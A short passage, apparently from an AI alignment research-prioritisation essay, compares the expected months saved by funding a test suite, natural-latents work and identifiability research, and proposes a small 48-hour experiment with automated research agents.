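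Other inputs besides the chance of a shift can change the order. If that chance stays at 20% but automated researchers can use the suite to find methods that people would otherwise have to find, the time saved might double from 6 months to 12. The suite's expected saving would then be 2.4 months, which would put it first. Doubling both transfer chances for natural latents from 10% to 20% also gives an expected saving of 2.4 months, and nobody has the evidence to tell 10% from 20%. Identifiability of two-valued variables would need nearly five times its current value to lead at a 20% chance of a shift, so the case for funding it separately is weak unless the developers stop.

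Someone who doubts that a shift is coming can justify the test suite only if they expect automated researchers to use it. A group could check that expectation with little effort by building one small environment with a button and a wire, giving it to a few agents for 48 hours, and seeing whether the readouts they find also work in a second environment the agents never saw.
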